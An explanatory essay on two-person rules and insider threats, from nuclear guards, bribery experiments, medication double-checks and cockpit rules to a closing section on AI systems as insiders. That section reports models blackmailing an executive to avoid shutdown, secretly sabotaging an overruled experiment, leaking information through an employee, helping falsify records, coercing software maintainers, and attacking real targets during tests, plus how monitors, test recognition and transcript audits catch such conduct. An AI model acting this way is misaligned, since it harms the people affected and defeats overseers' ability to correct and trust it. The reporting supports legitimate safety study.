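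A disloyal guard can cause the harm that guards are meant to prevent, as when Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards murdered her. Sagan later said that insiders had carried out or helped with every nuclear material theft whose circumstances are known, according to CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*.

Common-mode failure can happen without disloyalty, as Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment in 2020 showed. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, points out that adding spare systems cannot reduce the chance of failure below the chance of the common cause.

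Sagan's example of social shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective. Each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, because each relies more on the others. If the guards fail independently, the chance that at least one of n guards succeeds is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the effectiveness of each guard. Two guards at 60% give 84%, three at 45% give 83%, and four at 30% give 76%. With six guards, each one's effectiveness has fallen to zero and the site has no protection.

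*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same issue of the journal, argued that nobody had measured how much guards shirk and that a small change in the assumption gives a very different result. If each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, rather than by 15 percentage points, the second guard lowers it from 75% to about 64% and the third to about 54%. Bunn also tried a loss of 5%.

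| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought a proportional loss more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently do not believe that guards become useless after the first handful. This is only moderately strong evidence because, as Sagan noted, leaders also hire guards after a disaster so that the public sees them doing something.

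All three assumptions favour a second guard, so the disagreement is mostly about larger numbers of guards. With these figures, shirking would cancel the benefit of a second guard only if it cut each guard's effectiveness from 75% to 50%, since two guards at 50% are together 75% effective. Such a drop would be large but not impossible.

Bunn also gave reasons why additional guards might make each other more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win. A larger force can also spare people for a two-person rule on critical tasks, and is less vulnerable to a single traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, each side has four people, but one traitor among twenty guards makes little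 difference.

He conceded that hiring guards quickly could do harm in ways Sagan had not mentioned. Managers might skimp on background checks and training, hold down pay, or make existing guards work longer hours. Interviews suggested that all of this was happening at some American plants after 2001.

Bunn proposed settling the question with data from mock attacks, in which both sides carry harmless laser weapons. But guards know when a test is taking place, so they may shirk less than on an ordinary night. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because a guard force is unlikely to look hard for evidence of its own shirking.

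#### Overcompensation and the Challenger launch

Sagan's remaining objection was that people offset added safety by taking more risks. He cited research that found more children were poisoned after laws required safety caps on aspirin bottles, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

His main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened both of the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its boosters. Engineers regarded the secondary ring as a backup to the primary one. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that the primary ring might not seal in the cold. Four senior Thiokol managers first supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the secondary ring.

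Other writers have blamed political pressure to launch, or an engineering culture that had gradually accepted warning signs as normal. The managers' recollections support Sagan's view that the backup ring reassured them, but do not show that the managers would have delayed the launch if there had been only one ring. The case is also an example of common-mode failure, because the same weather made both the original ring and its backup fail.

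#### A simulation of the three problems

In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan built a computer model of a site whose managers hire more guards whenever they think security is too low. He added Sagan's three problems to the model separately, then together.

In the model, common-mode failure made hiring more guards backfire. Managers can properly supervise only a certain number of guards. Beyond that number, infiltrators get in more easily, security falls, and the managers respond by hiring still more guards. Neither social shirking nor overcompensation made hiring backfire by itself, but shirking wasted money and made infiltration worse, and overcompensation led managers to open more risky facilities until the site had no margin left.

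The result for shirking depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, which means that once a force is large enough, adding guards always makes it stronger. But on his figures, guards in a force 20% larger than necessary are only 70% effective, so that force is only 84% as strong as one of the right size (1.2 × 70%).

His remedy was to expand supervisory capacity along with the guard force, which kept security in the model close to the desired level. He had no data on how many guards a real manager can supervise, so the model cannot show that number. It mainly shows that hiring and supervision have to grow together if the risk of infiltration depends on how well managers watch their staff.

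### Bribing two people instead of one

Anti-corruption organisations often recommend the four-eyes principle, reasoning that two officials are harder to bribe than one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich.

A player in the role of briber could send an official up to 12 units of experimental money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could refuse it. An official who accepted had two options:

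- deliver the favour, which cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public;
- do nothing, which let the official keep the bribe and cost the public only 4.

The public consisted of other participants in most sessions and the charity Doctors Without Borders in the rest. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did what a briber wanted could hope for more bribes later.

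In half of the sessions, two officials made these decisions together. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, each learned how the other had voted and they voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for a minute. If they still did not agree after that, the less corrupt option took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Lone officials completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If two officials had each held a veto and voted independently at the lone officials' rate, the figure would have been about 6%.

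In the full-bribe version, the officials' first votes on whether to deliver the favour differed in 32% of cases, and 73% of those cases still ended in a corrupt deal. If the first votes had been final, the pairs would have completed about 24% of deals, almost the same as lone officials. Most of the increase therefore came after the officials learned that they disagreed. This comparison is only approximate, because they may have voted less carefully the first time, knowing they could change their minds.

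Schikora also classified 132 statements from the officials' messages. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 56% contained strategic arguments for making money from the briber. Some of those recommended refusing a small bribe to get a larger one in the next round. When someone mentioned the harm, an argument for keeping the briber happy usually followed.

The 25% and the 47% count successful corrupt deals, not all dishonest behavior. An official who took the bribe and did nothing was dishonest, but the deal counted as a failure. Part of the increase may be because pairs were better than individuals at seeing that a reliable corrupt relationship paid more over ten rounds.

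The experiment also made collusion unusually safe, because both officials automatically shared the gains and neither could report the other. In a bank, a cashier who wants a colleague's help with a theft has to reveal the plan and offer a share, and the colleague may go to the manager. Schikora's result is good evidence that a veto does little to prevent an act from which both people profit, but weaker evidence about a bank where the checker has no share in the theft.

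#### Larger groups and pairs of bribers

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups of three in Germany and China. Group members could talk to each other and had to agree on a decision. The data, which Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published as *Converted data*, cover 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai. In both countries, groups were more corrupt than individuals, whether offering or receiving bribes.

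Only German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. In Germany, all-female groups were the most honest and all-male groups the most corrupt, but in China mixed groups were the most corrupt. Because the pattern differed between the two countries, employers should probably not choose pairs by gender on this evidence.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, instead put a second person on the briber's side. Both bribers had to agree to pay, and they could not communicate. Adding a second briber made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Repetition therefore does not always favour corruption, although it may have helped Schikora's officials build a profitable relationship with the briber.

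#### Letting the officials talk

Imke Horten, a student at the University of Passau, noticed that corruption had risen in experiments where groups could talk and fallen in the one where pairs could not. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) tested whether communication explained the difference. A firm could offer two officials €2 each, and the deal went through only if both accepted. In one version the officials decided separately, and in the other they could chat for 30 seconds first. The 177 participants got new partners in each of five rounds.

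Chatting hardly changed how often individual officials accepted bribes, which rose from 50% to 52%. But it made the two officials more likely to decide the same way. The share of cases in which both accepted rose from 25% to 41%, and the share in which both refused rose from 25% to 38%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of c, the chance that the checker is disloyal given that the agent is. When the first official accepted, the second also accepted about 47% of the time without the chat (25 out of 53) and about 79% with it (41 out of 52). The chat made the officials' decisions much less independent, without making individual officials noticeably more corrupt. Even so, two officials who could talk completed fewer corrupt deals than one official deciding alone, who would presumably have accepted roughly 50%.

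This was a seminar paper, and its experiment had low stakes. Participants received snacks instead of the money shown on the screen, and the experimenter represented harm to society by tearing up a blank sheet of paper. Horten's statistical test also treated each bribe as a separate observation, although the same people made decisions in several rounds, so the result is less certain than it looks.

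#### A monitor with no share in the bribe

In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues studied a second person who had no part in the deal. They recruited 2,506 people in nine countries for an online experiment. An investor could offer a public servant a bribe of up to 20 points, and an accepted bribe took 15 points from a third person. Some investors faced a monitor, who could pay 5 points to report them. A report had a 50% chance of costing the investor 20 points.

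The monitor could not block the bribe and received none of it. A monitor who reported a bribe lost 5 points and gained nothing. A purely selfish monitor would therefore never report, and an investor who expected this would ignore the monitor. Investors were still about 10 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe when there was a monitor.

The reason seems to have been that investors feared being reported. Those who expected a report were about 20 points less likely to offer a bribe, and once Alysandratos and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the monitor's presence had almost no further effect. But the experiment did not assign expectations at random. Honest investors may expect others to be honest too, which would produce some of the same correlation.

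Investors were not very good at predicting which monitors would report. They expected German monitors to be about 9 points more likely to report than American ones, but the monitors' decisions did not support this. Monitors were 5 to 7 points less likely to report an investor from their own country. A company that wants an independent monitor therefore has some reason to choose one from outside the group under review, even if none of the people involved know each other.

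The experiments differ in several ways at once, so a comparison cannot isolate the effect of each feature.

| Experiment | Additional person | Shares the gains? | Can talk first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schikora | Second official | Yes | After disagreeing | Corrupt deals rose from 25% to 42–47% |
| Bühren and colleagues | Two more bribers or officials | Yes | Yes | More corruption, except among German women |
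| Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch | Second briber | Yes | No | No effect in one round, fewer bribes in repeated play |
| Alysandratos and colleagues | Outside monitor | No | No | Offers fell by about 10 points |

Separate interests probably matter most, because they give the checker a reason to refuse, or at least remove a reason to agree. Keeping people apart until they have voted also helps, and takes little effort. Some colleagues need to talk to do their jobs, but an organisation can record each person's decision before the discussion and ask anyone who changes theirs to explain why.

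### Double-checking medicines

Bribery experiments provide evidence about c, the risk of collusion. Hospitals provide better evidence about m, the share of problems an honest checker misses, because nurses give many medicines a day and mistakes are common. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent double-check, each nurse examines the prescription, dose and patient without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, such as by naming the drug and dose before handing over the syringe.

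In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses did one for only 36 of them, or 1%. They did primed checks on another 92.5%, meaning that a second nurse took part but did not check independently.

The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a mandatory double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These high rates include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing, and most errors would not have injured anyone. Checking took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital and cost A$2.7 million a year.

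The comparison is limited because nurses skipped or failed to complete only 231 of the mandatory checks, perhaps in unusual circumstances. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, since there were so few.

When a double-check was optional, nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. A double-check may help more when someone is unsure and wants one than when a rule requires one every time, but the nurses who asked might also have been more careful in other ways.

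#### Independent checks in simulations

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, gave pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted errors in the medication. In one comparison, 7 of 21 pairs who had to double-check found the error, against 2 of 22 pairs in the single-check group. The second check helped, but two-thirds of the pairs who used it still missed the error.

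A larger trial, published in March 2026, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each nurse used both single checks and independent double-checks in a two-hour simulation in which the researchers had planted errors among the medicines. The nurses found 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double-checks.

The improvement was smaller than two independent checks would have given. If one nurse misses 34% of errors and a colleague's misses are unrelated, the two together should miss 34% of 34%, or about 11%. The table shows the same calculation for experienced nurses and for those with less than five years' experience.

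| Nurses | Missed with a single check | Expected with two unrelated checks | Missed with a double-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 11% | 22% |
| Experienced | 37% | 14% | 18% |
| Early career | 27% | 7% | 33% |

Experienced nurses came fairly close to the ideal. Early-career nurses did no better with a double-check, and their slightly worse results could easily be due to chance. Some errors are harder to see than others, so two people will tend to miss the same ones even if both work hard.

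The trial also found signs of social shirking. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Alone, they found 73% of errors, which implies roughly 58% as first checkers. If those figures are comparable, the second nurse caught only about a fifth of what the first had missed, so shirking by the first nurse is only part of the explanation. The second may have trusted the first or been reluctant to correct a colleague.

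Double-checking added about five minutes for each set of medicines. Nurses might prevent more harm by spending that time on something else. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* argues for ending mandatory double-checks and cites an evaluation of a hospital that ended them for high-risk medicines. The evaluation covered 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital.

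That is reassuring, but serious medication errors are rare enough that a modest increase in deaths might not have shown up. It is also too strong to call independent checks by experienced nurses "ineffective", since they cut the share of missed errors by about half in the 2026 trial. The evidence against primed checks is stronger, because they take as much of a second nurse's time and gave no measurable benefit in Sydney.

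Shirking also occurs when people watch machines. In a 2018 laboratory study, the psychologist Dietlind Cymek found that people who monitored an automated process with a partner checked it less often than people who had sole responsibility for it. Someone with several tasks may sensibly spend less time on one that a colleague is also doing, but if both partners do this, the process gets less attention than either expects.

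### The two-person cockpit rule after Germanwings

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain tried to break down the door but could not get in. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after September 2001 to stop hijackers. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz two weeks before the crash, but nobody had told the airline.

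An airliner with two pilots has something close to a two-person rule, except when one of them goes to the lavatory. American airlines sent a flight attendant into the cockpit until the pilot returned. Three days after the Germanwings crash of March 2015, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that European airlines also keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, and many adopted the rule within days.

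Pilots' organisations objected that a flight attendant is not trained to fly and may not recognise a dangerous setting on the controls. The same lack of knowledge would disqualify a person from a nuclear two-person team. The organisations also argued that each change of places keeps the cockpit door open for longer, which could help a hijacker, and that the rule gives more people access to the cockpit, any of whom might have bad intentions.

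The objection about training is weaker than it sounds, because a flight attendant in the Germanwings cockpit would not have needed to know how to fly. The captain was knocking on the door during the descent, which lasted about ten minutes, and the attendant would only have had to open it. However, Lubitz might have attacked the attendant first or chosen a faster manoeuvre. American investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 to the relief co-pilot's actions, a finding that Egypt rejected. By the American account, the captain returned to the cockpit soon after the dive began but could not save the aircraft.

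The argument about the door is harder to assess because pilots very rarely crash airliners deliberately and hijackers very rarely get the chance to rush an open cockpit door, so there are too few cases to compare the two risks. A small increase in the risk of hijacking on every flight could outweigh the benefit of the rule, but nobody has measured the increase or the benefit.

In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let airlines decide after assessing their risks, provided they took other precautions, such as psychological assessment and support for pilots. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and its sister airlines dropped the rule in 2017. In 2018 the European Union adopted requirements for psychological assessment before employment, peer support programmes and alcohol testing. These measures may reach a pilot months before a crisis, which a flight attendant in the cockpit cannot do, but they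 depend on pilots admitting to problems that could end their careers.

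## Treating AI systems as insiders, 2025–2026

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) propose that organisations screen and monitor AI systems much as they do pilots and other trusted employees. Paul Martin used to run the British government agency that advised on protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that it works equally well for an "entity".

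Companies have started to give AI systems access that only employees used to have. An AI agent, which carries out tasks rather than just answering questions, may read a company's email, rewrite its software and pay its suppliers. Martin and Mercer's definition excludes systems that have not yet betrayed anyone, but organisations have to check those systems too.

### Comparing human and AI insiders

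Martin and Mercer compare the two kinds of insider on a number of characteristics. Six of them bear directly on how an organisation might design a check:

| Characteristic | Human insider | AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | May know that an act is illicit, or may do harm unwittingly | Instructions may call for deception, a goal may require it, or it may emerge without anyone planning it |
| Outside influence | A foreign state or a gang may recruit or coerce an employee | An attacker may slip instructions into text that the system reads |
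| Covertness | Hides to avoid being caught | Works faster than people, may have learned from accounts of past cases, and is hard to understand |
| Timing | Usually turns harmful after joining | May arrive with a fault, or acquire one from new data or altered instructions |
| Access | Tends to gain access with each change of job | Often has broad access from the start, and may talk a manager into giving it more |
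| Accountability | Courts can punish | Nobody has settled whether the system, its developer or its user should answer for harm |

Experience with AI gives some support to the entry on timing. Before Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model pursued the aims its developers intended. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. The model probably had not changed in the meantime, since the company itself found long tasks difficult to test in so short a time, whereas an employee who turns to theft after ten years may have changed. In both cases, an organisation that stops checking once it grants access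 will miss a large part of the problem.

Martin and Mercer's claim that AI insiders will be harder to detect than human ones is more doubtful. An employer can record every file an AI agent opens and every command it issues, and can often read the text in which the agent works through a problem, whereas no bank has such a record of its cashiers.

Outside influence may be a bigger problem for AI than the table suggests. An attacker who finds wording that misleads an AI model might be able to use it against every company that runs the model. The gang that kidnapped the families of two Belfast bank managers, by contrast, would have had to repeat the crime to rob another branch.

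### Vetting and monitoring

Martin and Mercer's scheme applies some protective measures before an organisation trusts someone and others afterwards, with governance and workplace culture supporting both. Few of the usual checks on job applicants carry over directly, because an AI system has no school certificates, debts or suspicious travel. Martin and Mercer suggest rough substitutes. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. The place where a developer built the model may matter in somewhat the same way as an applicant's nationality. An official body could also keep a record of wrongdoing by AI systems, like a criminal record.

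Developers write their own model cards, so a cautious customer will also want independent tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has carried out some. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for willingness to sabotage AI safety research and confirmed no case of it. AISI had earlier called this kind of testing significantly harder than testing ability, because the tester has to find out what a model will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave. Banks have the same difficulty with cashiers, whose arithmetic is easier to test than their honesty.

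Measures that apply after access is granted include confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns and software that flags unusual behaviour. Martin and Mercer also suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work, though this helps less if the models share faults.

They call their own field's evidence on both human and AI insiders "flimsy". *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an earlier version of their argument published by the British defence think tank RUSI in January 2025, concedes that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them. Likewise, most background checks on future fraudsters in the fraud examiners' survey had found nothing wrong. A measure's standard use on employees is therefore only weak evidence that it will work on AI. But researchers can test measures far more easily on AI systems than on employees,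 by putting the same model into the same tempting situation hundreds of times.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

The best-known experiments of this kind are in "Agentic Misalignment", which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company, along with a goal such as serving American interests. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

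Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched their own. Models from every developer blackmailed or leaked at least some of the time.

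Lynch and colleagues also varied the scenario and found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was enough to produce harmful acts. With neither, the blackmail almost disappeared. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rates but did not eliminate them. The pattern looks similar to human cases, because most of the computer saboteurs that Bunn and Sagan mention also had a grievance at work.

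#### Criticisms of realism

Lynch and colleagues designed the scenarios to leave few acceptable options, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an AI system would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. They also acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown side by side might have suggested blackmail to the model. A model trained on a great deal of fiction may expect conspicuous details to matter later, as readers of fiction do.

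Some models may also have noticed that the situation was artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of runs when it stated that it believed the scenario was real, and in about 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This weakens the simplest version of the objection, that models blackmail only because they recognise a test. But the experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, and a model may misreport what it believes.

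Anthropic's later research supports the comparison with fiction. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tool use. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what AI characters usually do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

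That explanation makes the model seem less like an embittered employee, but it gives an executive in Kyle's position little reassurance, because a threatening email does the same damage whether the model is trying to preserve itself or continuing a story.

### Giving the agent a way to object

In late 2025, Francesca Gomez tested measures adapted from insider-risk management on the same blackmail scenario, using 10 models and 66,600 samples. Her study was based partly on the idea that people under pressure are more likely to do harm when they see no legitimate way to resolve the problem, so she gave the models an escalation channel outside the control of the managers in the story. Using it guaranteed a pause and an independent review.

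Without any added measures, the models chose blackmail in about 39% of samples, averaged across models and conditions. The rate fell to about 1.2% with the channel, and to 0.85% when compliance bulletins were also added to the emails.

This is a much larger effect than most studies of human personnel security can show, and Gomez could measure it properly because she controlled each model's input. The channel gave the models another way to pursue the goal and removed the deadline, without threatening punishment, so blackmail was unnecessary as well as wrong. A company could offer something similar quite cheaply, although each pause would take up a reviewer's time.

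The result may not extend to an agent that expects the review to go against it. A misaligned AI whose aims no honest reviewer would approve has little reason to request a review, except perhaps to gain time. Gomez also found that two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes used the affair for coercion even when nothing threatened them or their goals, so pressure evidently does not explain all the harmful behaviour. The channel eliminated this coercion too.

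### Retraining the insider

An employer can send a dishonest clerk on an ethics course, but it cannot change the clerk's dispositions directly. AI developers can at least attempt this with a model. Kutasov and colleagues started with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in 22% of runs, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They then compared different kinds of additional training:

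| Additional training material | Harmful choices afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values | about 3% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advised people on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because the training examples did not resemble the test. In the examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the model could not have passed by memorising the right response to an email about a shutdown.

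Training on close copies of the test scenarios lowered the rate of blackmail but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Managers at the Y-12 nuclear complex made a similar mistake when they told guards which buildings a mock attack would target. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models stopped blackmailing in tests from Haiku 4.5 onwards, but for Haiku 4.5 this is fairly weak evidence of good character. Claude Opus 4.5's 0% blackmail rate is stronger evidence, because Anthropic did not train that model on the copied scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues still caution that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not think of.

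### What newer models do

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) looked for such situations by using an AI tool to run simulated workplaces and searching the results for serious failures. They then ran each of the scenarios below 20 times with each of 12 or 13 newer models.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would stop a model from reporting on its own states. The team leader considers the objection, overrules it and restricts the agent's right to post about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one case it replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment appeared to succeed but changed nothing, and admitted this only when the team leader asked precise questions. Lynch and colleagues found one concealed intervention in 220 runs among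 the other 11 models. Several of those models often blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

Models leaked confidential information in only 9 of 260 runs in which they believed their company was about to publish a false safety claim and managers had rejected their concern. Some used a less direct route. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the email. The model then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence, explained how she could make it public, and drafted the message she posted. A rule that only people may send information outside the company therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because an agent may persuade a person to send it.

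The fraud scenario reversed these roles. The founder of a failing start-up had paid himself $35,000 and asked the agent on his laptop to help tidy up the records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with them in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. A human accomplice usually wants a share of the money, but some AI agents will help for nothing. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on thieves having trouble finding help.

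These numbers are not a ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues kept adjusting the scenarios until particular models failed. A model with a low rate may simply not have had a scenario designed for it. Twenty runs per model are also too few for precise estimates. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being in a test, but the model may still have recognised the test.

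At least one similar act has happened outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him personally to coerce him into reversing the decision.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

A more serious case occurred in July 2026 during a test by AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They deliberately gave it internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

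In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The maintainer had to approve the code, and so was in effect the checker under a four-eyes rule. The model tried to make one party look like many by inventing several supporters, much as the New York company secretary had done with signatures in the 1880s.

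According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on 28 July. They did not need to understand the model's motives to do this, because an alarm on outgoing data works the same way whether the cause is a spy, a confused employee or an AI agent.

The motives still matter because they affect what might prevent the next case. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI did not at first know whether the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in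 situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

The model's behavior looks less like an honest mistake than like that of an employee who wants to finish a job and accepts any excuse for ignoring a rule. If the model had been misinformed, the correction should have helped. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had blamed that summer's incidents on motivated reasoning and the harmful pursuit of a narrow task, and in October the company called the conduct in the AISI test "a severe form of dishonesty".

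The conditions of the test were unusual. The Record quotes AISI's advice to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance" and reports that the institute accepted some responsibility for the test's design. The risk would have been lower at a company that kept its safeguards on and restricted internet access. But the problem does not seem to be limited to one model. AISI later built a test with 100 varied scenarios, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and models from other developers showed similar faults. In a September notice, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much they had improved.

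### What might deter an AI system

Most protection against human insiders depends on what employees stand to lose. Few of these deterrents have a close counterpart for AI:

| What restrains an employee | Nearest counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Prison or a fine | None for the system, although a court might penalise its developer or user |
| Dismissal | Replacement or retraining |
| Reputation | A public record of misconduct, which could cost the developer customers |
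| Family and friends | None |
| Fear of discovery | Possibly, if the model behaves better when it expects someone to notice |

Martin and Mercer discuss deterrence mainly as a way to influence the people behind an attack. An organisation could persuade hostile states or criminals that it would detect and expose any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider. This seems sensible because the attackers have something to lose even if the AI does not, but it does not address an AI system that goes wrong on its own.

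Threatening the system itself could make it behave worse. In the 2025 experiments, the prospect of replacement was one reason models resorted to blackmail. A warning that misconduct will lead to shutdown might restrain an agent that expects to be caught, but it also gives an agent that has already broken a rule a reason to hide the violation. Gomez's escalation channel avoids this problem because an agent loses nothing by using it.

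Expecting to be observed also affects AI systems less predictably than it affects people. A cashier who notices a camera will probably leave the money alone. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it said it was in a test, but Mythos 5 used the belief that its targets were simulated as an excuse to attack them. A soldier who thinks a battle is a drill may likewise do things he would otherwise refuse to do. Visible monitoring could therefore help with some models and do harm with others, unless it makes clear that the consequences are real.

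AI agents also lack some human vulnerabilities, such as gambling debts or children who could be taken hostage. But an agent may still act on principle, as Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to do when it sabotaged the experiment it objected to. Penalties tend to work badly on people who believe they are doing right, so the fact that AI can't be imprisoned matters less in those cases.

### Tools without a human equivalent

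Testers can run one AI model through the same situation many times and change a single sentence between runs. A bank cannot repeatedly test a cashier this way, because the cashier would remember the earlier occasions. If the model does harm in a share r of runs, the chance that n independent runs all show no harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. A model that does harm in about 14% of runs therefore has a 5% chance of showing none in 20 runs. With 1,000 runs, a model has the same 5% chance of showing no harm if its harm rate is about 0.3%.

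Even a rate of 0.3% would mean about 300 harmful acts in 100,000 tasks, and that estimate holds only if the model treats the tests like real work. Researchers have begun to examine this by looking inside the model. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, which armed forces cannot do to an officer in a screening interview. The model's rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Part of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, which the 0% result alone could not have shown.

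Organisations can also search an AI system's past conduct on a scale that no personnel department could attempt. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then used an automated filter to scan roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the filter flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

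The second search is reassuring about the incidents it looked for, but like any audit, it came too late to prevent them, and one had happened in January. It also relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

### Objections to the analogy

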